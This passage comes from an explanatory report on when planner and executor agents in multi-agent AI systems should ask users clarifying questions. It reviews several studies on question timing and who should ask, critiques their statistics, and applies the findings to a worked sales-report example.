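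On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore and 11% when it had only the task description and a way to ask. A planner that leaves all the searching to its executors is in much the same position as Opus without exploration when it decides whether to ask. Part of the drop comes from the benchmark's design, because the blockers were chosen to be hard to see in advance. A planner without tools may therefore catch the ambiguity in "last quarter", which is visible in the request, but miss the two country fields, which aren't. No study has measured this.

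It is also unclear whether planning makes gaps in a request easier or harder to notice. When Pu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write an explicit plan before acting, it asked questions in 80% of office tasks, more than with the other prompting methods in that comparison. They suggest that planning exposes uncertainty. However, in their main results, the same model asked questions in 87% of the same tasks, apparently without the planning prompt. The agent also carried out its own plan, whereas a planner that delegates the work might skip details that it would have to face if it wrote the database query itself.

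The consequences of missing a gap probably differ too, because a single agent has more chances to notice it later. The same rate of early questions could therefore lead to more failures in a hub-and-spoke system, but none of these studies tested both designs on the same requests.

A builder can test a particular planner without waiting for that research. They can take 100 past requests whose meaning is known, make a copy of each with an important detail removed, and run the planner on both versions, stopping it after it has written its briefs. The share of incomplete requests that lead to a relevant question shows how often the planner detects a missing detail. The share of complete requests that lead to any question shows how often it would question the manager unnecessarily. If the planner detects 80 of the 100 missing details, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

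## Who should ask, and how early

A planner that notices gaps in a request still has to decide which questions to ask, which to leave to the executors, and how long each can wait. In the sales example, it could ask the manager about the quarter before writing any briefs, and let the data executor ask later which of the two country fields to use. One experiment compared systems that differed in which agents could question the user. Another supplied missing information at different points in a task and measured how much it still helped. Neither used a planner that divides a request among executors, so their results may not fully apply to one.

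### The supervisor, the experts or both

Lin and colleagues' clarifier chooses which agent should answer a question. Acikgoz and colleagues studied which agent should question the user, using a booking system called MAC. A supervisor passes each user message to one of five experts, which deal with restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. Each expert can use the database for its own field, but the supervisor can't see any of the databases.

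At each turn, the supervisor judges whether the user's message is ambiguous. If it is, the supervisor asks the user one question and the turn ends. Otherwise, it picks an expert, which makes its own judgement and either asks one question or does the work. The user's next message goes back to the supervisor, and this repeats until the conversation ends or reaches a limit of about 20 turns.

The instructions divide questions between the supervisor and the experts according to the knowledge each question requires. The supervisor asks about problems it can detect with common sense. For example, "Find me a good place" could mean a place to eat or a place to stay, and "Tell me about trains" could be a request for a timetable or a ticket. The experts ask about missing booking details, subjective terms such as "a nice place", contradictory requirements, and names that match nothing in the database.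 The division is slightly unclear. In the paper's opening example, the supervisor asks how many people will be dining, but the instructions in the appendix forbid it to ask about the number of people.

The researchers tested four versions of the system on 1,000 conversations from MultiWOZ 2.4, a standard collection of booking dialogues. They ran each version through the conversations five times. GPT-4o played the supervisor, the experts and the simulated user, and judged whether the result met all the user's requirements.

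| Who could ask | Mean success (± standard deviation) | Best of five runs | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7% ± 0.9 | 54.5% | 6.53 |
| Experts only | 54.9% ± 1.0 | 55.6% | 5.53 |
| Supervisor only | 55.5% ± 1.9 | 57.1% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% ± 2.1 | 62.3% | 4.86 |

The abstract reports that questions at both levels raised success by 7.8 points, from 54.5% to 62.3%, but this compares the best run of each version. That favours the version whose results vary most, here the one with questions at both levels. The means differ by 4.7 points, still far more than the variation between runs would explain.

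The experiment doesn't show whether the supervisor or the experts should ask if only one level can. The supervisor-only version did 0.6 points better than the experts-only version, but with five runs each, that difference has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Letting both levels ask raised success by 2.9 points over the supervisor alone, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain.

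Questions also made the conversations about a quarter shorter. A system that doesn't ask may give answers that the user has to correct, and each correction takes a turn. In the rule *p* × *L* > *c*, the burden of asking, *c*, can therefore be close to zero or even negative if the user would have had to supply the information anyway. However, a simulated user never gets tired of questions, as a real user might, and in about 1% of conversations the agent and the simulated user got stuck repeating the same question and reply.

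Acikgoz and colleagues then removed some of the full system's instructions. Without the supervisor's main rules on ambiguity, mean success fell by 6.2 points, to 52.2%. Without the experts' rules on missing or vague booking details, it fell by 2.2 points, to 56.2%. The researchers conclude that the supervisor's questions are especially important.

But 52.2% is lower than the 54.9% the system achieved when only the experts could ask, and lower than the 53.7% with no questions at all. If the 6.2-point drop came only from losing the supervisor's questions, the score should have been close to that of the experts-only version. Perhaps the shortened instructions also made the supervisor worse in some other way, for instance by leaving it with rules that prompted less useful questions. The main experiment gives a smaller and more plausible difference. Adding the supervisor's questions to the experts'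 raised success by 3.5 points, and adding the experts' questions to the supervisor's raised it by 2.9.

A single agent that could ask questions completed 52.4% of the tasks, 6 points less than MAC with questions at both levels. But MAC did slightly better than this single agent even when none of its agents could ask. The gap therefore probably comes partly from giving each expert a narrower job, and only partly from better questions. Questions also helped with other models, raising MAC's success rate by 4.7 points with GPT-4o mini and by about 7 points with Qwen3-235B.

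MAC's supervisor routes the request to an expert without dividing it. If the supervisor leaves something unclear, the expert can ask the user on the same turn, before any other agent has acted on a guess. In the sales example, a vague or mistaken reading goes to four executors, and none of them can reach the manager. MAC is good evidence that agents with different knowledge should each be able to ask questions, but it can't show how much harm a planner does by asking too late.

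MAC's experts can ask the user questions directly, but some products prevent executors from doing this. The subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code have no tool for it. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a similar limit in OpenClaw, an agent program available through chat services such as Slack and Telegram. Its main sessions can ask the user one to three questions and wait for the answers, but hidden subagents can't. In systems like these, executors' questions can reach the user only if the main agent passes them on.

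### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which appeared in May 2026, begins with a simple model of why late answers help less. Let VOI(0) be the value of an answer at the start of a task and VOI(*t*) its value at a later time *t*. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the work already committed, meaning work that depended on the missing information and that the agent has done without it. Then

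VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

For the sales request, an answer that settles everything is worth 18 minutes at the start and at most 9 minutes once the system has committed half of the work. A question that takes the manager 3 minutes can't be worth asking after *C* passes 5/6, or about 83%.

(The paper formally defines *C* as a share of the actions taken so far. On that definition, *C* would be 1 if the very first action depended on the missing fact, even with the whole task still ahead. A share of all the work that depends on the fact fits the argument better.)

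The bound assumes that an agent can't undo committed work. That is true of an email to the board, but the system can rerun a database query. If it can redo the note before the manager sees it, a late answer may use extra computing time but still save the manager most of the 60 minutes. The bound is therefore most useful for work that is hard or impossible to redo.

Under the model, different kinds of information should lose value at different speeds. An answer about the goal should lose value quickly because the goal affects almost every action. An answer about which data to use should lose value more slowly because it affects fewer steps and an agent can often find the right source by exploring. A late answer about a constraint may even do harm, because the agent has to reconcile it with work that already violates the constraint.

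To test these predictions, the researchers took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' set. They first ran each task with complete instructions to find out how many actions each model usually needed. They then ran the incomplete version and inserted the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number. The fact arrived as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs, so the results don't depend on whether they notice a gap.

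The experiment consisted of more than 6,000 single-agent runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one of the three task sets, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the share of cases, each pairing one task with one model, in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real programs.

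| Task set and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
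| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the user's goal was almost as useful after 10% of the run as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. The agents chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, but the user wanted CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

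Input information gave a smaller benefit that faded more slowly. When a task mentioned a customer database but not which table held the records, the agents looked through the tables and eventually found the right one. This took extra steps but made them less dependent on the user's answer.

These results come from few cases. The goal row for MCP-Atlas has only 18, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.39 means 7 successes instead of 14. The timings are also coarse because the tasks are short. In a task of six actions, the 10% and 30% messages both arrive at the first action. On MCP-Atlas, timing had almost no effect for constraints, but the agents succeeded in only 12% of those cases even with complete instructions, so an answer could improve little.

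The abstract claims that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint makes performance worse than never supplying it, but the paper's results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying any of the four kinds of information at 70% or 90% gave better results than never supplying it. For example, goal information supplied at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. Across all three task sets, 12 of the 22 results for late information are above the corresponding baseline without that information, 4 equal it and 6 are below it, three of them by a single percentage point.

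The advice to ask early still holds after this correction, but the advice against asking after the midpoint does not. A planner that finds halfway through a task that "last quarter" is unclear should still consider asking.

Agents also wasted more work when information arrived late. The researchers counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the message arrived but not in its run with complete instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions when the message arrived at 10% to 10.4 at 90%. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, the wasted share of actions before the message rose from zero to 21.7%. These figures are upper limits, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

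The office tasks are the closest of the three sets to the sales request, but we can learn little about timing from them. Even with complete instructions, agents succeeded on only 20% of the tasks used to test a missing goal and 29% of those used to test missing input. When the goal arrived during the run, they succeeded on 8% to 12% of the tasks, compared with 12% when it never arrived.

### When agents ask on their own

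The same study also let three models decide when to ask. Each worked through 100 sessions on seven incomplete office tasks, with a tool for questioning a simulated user and instructions to use it for any missing details.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
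| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That seems harsh, since every task lacked information and the model asked nothing in almost half of the sessions. It did ask some good questions, including whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal or calendar year. Claude asked less often and succeeded more, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that asking less helps.

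The researchers conclude that no model asked about a missing goal at the best time, which they put at about 10% of the way through the run. Their evidence for that figure comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, but the times in the table come from office tasks, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference. The conclusion may be right, but they didn't test it directly.

The rates also depend on the set-up. In Pu and colleagues' own tests on incomplete office tasks, the same three models asked far more often. Newer models have replaced all three, so a builder should measure how early a current planner asks instead of relying on these rates.

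### A separate stage for questions

A more recent experiment, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared coding agents that had to finish asking questions before writing any code with agents that could switch between asking and coding. It used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. The table shows the share of tasks on which the finished software passed every test, for these two versions and two further conditions.

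| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No answers from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers at any time during the work | 26% | 13% |
| Answers before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

Agents that had to ask first did much better than agents that could ask at any time, even though the latter could also have asked first. The agents that had to ask first also answered the researchers' questions about the requirements more accurately. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that learn new facts while coding may confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements.

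A planner could have the same problem. If the manager replies "fiscal quarter" after the planner has written "July to September" in its plan, in four briefs and in a test of the results, the planner has to replace every copy. Having a fixed stage for questions before the plan is written avoids this. The finding also agrees with the test of LangChain's research workflow, where one turn of questions during planning helped more than three turns during research.

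Asking questions during the work still raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success from 6%, when it asked none, to 26%, which is further evidence against giving up on late questions. When the agents stopped asking in the early stage, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. These were single agents, but a planner that asks first will probably also leave some questions for later.

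### What has to be settled before the briefs go out

Under the commitment model, a planner in a hub-and-spoke system has a stronger reason to ask early than a single agent does. A planner that misreads the quarter and sends four briefs at once commits four lines of work to the mistake, while a single agent commits one action at a time. This is an inference, because the timing study didn't test teams.

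Suppose the sales task contains 40 minutes of work that depends on the quarter. After 5 minutes, a single agent has committed an eighth of that work, so an answer that was worth 18 minutes at the start is still worth up to 15.75 minutes. If the planner sends all four briefs together, the executors can all start at once. The data executor writes its query, the analysis executor collects news from July to September, the chart executor sets up the axes and the text executor drafts the opening. After 5 minutes, they have committed half of the work, and the answer is worth at most 9 minutes.

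The planner should settle the goal before it sends any briefs. It should ask whether the board wants figures or a recommendation, because a recommendation needs a different analysis, chart and note.

The planner should also ask about the quarter first, although Pu and colleagues would class it as a constraint. It should ask "bookings or revenue" early too, because the answer affects every brief and the planner can see from the request that the choice is open. The timing study might suggest that this question can wait because it is about input, but the number of briefs that depend on an answer is a better guide than the category of the question.

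Rules about what the system may do, such as a ban on showing the board unaudited figures, belong at the start for another reason. An agent that doesn't know a rule can usually finish the work without discovering it, so nothing prompts the agent to ask. Huang and colleagues showed this in tests, and they advise users to state the permitted actions and data access first. A planner can check the company's records for such rules and ask if it finds none.

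The table divides the open points in the sales request on this basis.

| Open point | Briefs that depend on it | Who should raise it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures or a recommendation? | Analysis, chart and text | Planner | Before any brief goes out |
| Fiscal or calendar quarter? | All four | Planner | Before any brief goes out |
| Bookings or revenue? | All four | Planner | Before any brief goes out |
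| May the board see unaudited figures? | All four | Planner | Before any brief goes out |
| Customer's or sales office's country? | Data first, then the rest | Data executor, through the planner | Before the table reaches the analysis executor |
| Does the cancelled German contract count? | Data first, then the rest | Data executor, through the planner | Before the table reaches the analysis executor |
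| Bars or lines in the chart? | Chart | Nobody; the chart executor chooses | – |

This differs from MAC, where the agent with the knowledge to recognise an ambiguity asks about it. An accounting expert, for example, would ask about bookings and revenue. This works well in MAC because only one expert acts on each message, but in the sales example the other three executors would already be working when the question came up. If the planner doesn't know enough to see the ambiguity, it can consult the data executor before it writes the other briefs.

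### Questions that can wait for an executor

The choice of country field can wait because at first it affects only the data executor's query. Once the table goes to the analysis executor, that executor may build an explanation around a contract with a Moroccan customer. A sensible deadline for settling the choice is therefore when the data executor hands over its results. Halfway through the whole run could be too late, even though the timing study found input information useful up to that point.

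The planner can extend this deadline by sending the briefs in stages. The analysis executor can't do much without the table, so the planner could send only the data brief, wait for any questions about the database, and write the other three briefs with the answers in them. The other executors would lose a small head start. For a job with four independent parts, the delay would be longer, and the planner would have to weigh it against the work that a late answer could waste.

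Waiting for an executor to find a gap also has drawbacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents with unclear or missing information about sources and other inputs used an average of 67,000 more tokens per run than agents with complete instructions, and succeeded less often. If the planner already has information showing that the database has two country fields, it should settle which one to use before the data executor starts work.

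The executor also has to decide whether to search for an answer before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model in which several agents share one person. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also send a question, but the person is only sometimes free to answer.

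In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner than one without. In one example, there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer and a 50% chance that the person is free in any given period. An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, since it would waste time waiting for a reply. An agent with one piece of other work should ask at once. If the person is free, the agent does its other work while it waits for the answer. If not, it searches the records and withdraws the question if it finds the answer there.

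The data executor could follow the same policy. If it still has to remove duplicate contracts from the table, it can send the planner its question about the country field immediately and keep working on the duplicates. If it has already removed them and the database documentation probably explains which field the company uses, it should read the documentation before asking.

The order of questions also matters when several are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the person's next question by a score based on each task alone cannot always give the right choice. In their example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer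 B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C.

An executor sees only its own question, so it can't work out this order. The planner can if every question reaches it, which is a reason to send executors' questions through the planner even when they could contact the manager directly. In simulated cases with three or four tasks, a central policy that accounted for how the questions delay each other cost 18 to 31% less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

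The model treats the tasks as unrelated, such as separate purchases for one procurement manager, and assumes that every answer is correct. In the sales example, however, the manager's answer about the country field helps all four executors, so it is worth more than any one of them would estimate. The planner should therefore rank each question by all the work that depends on its answer, even if the executor that raised it could finish its own part without one.
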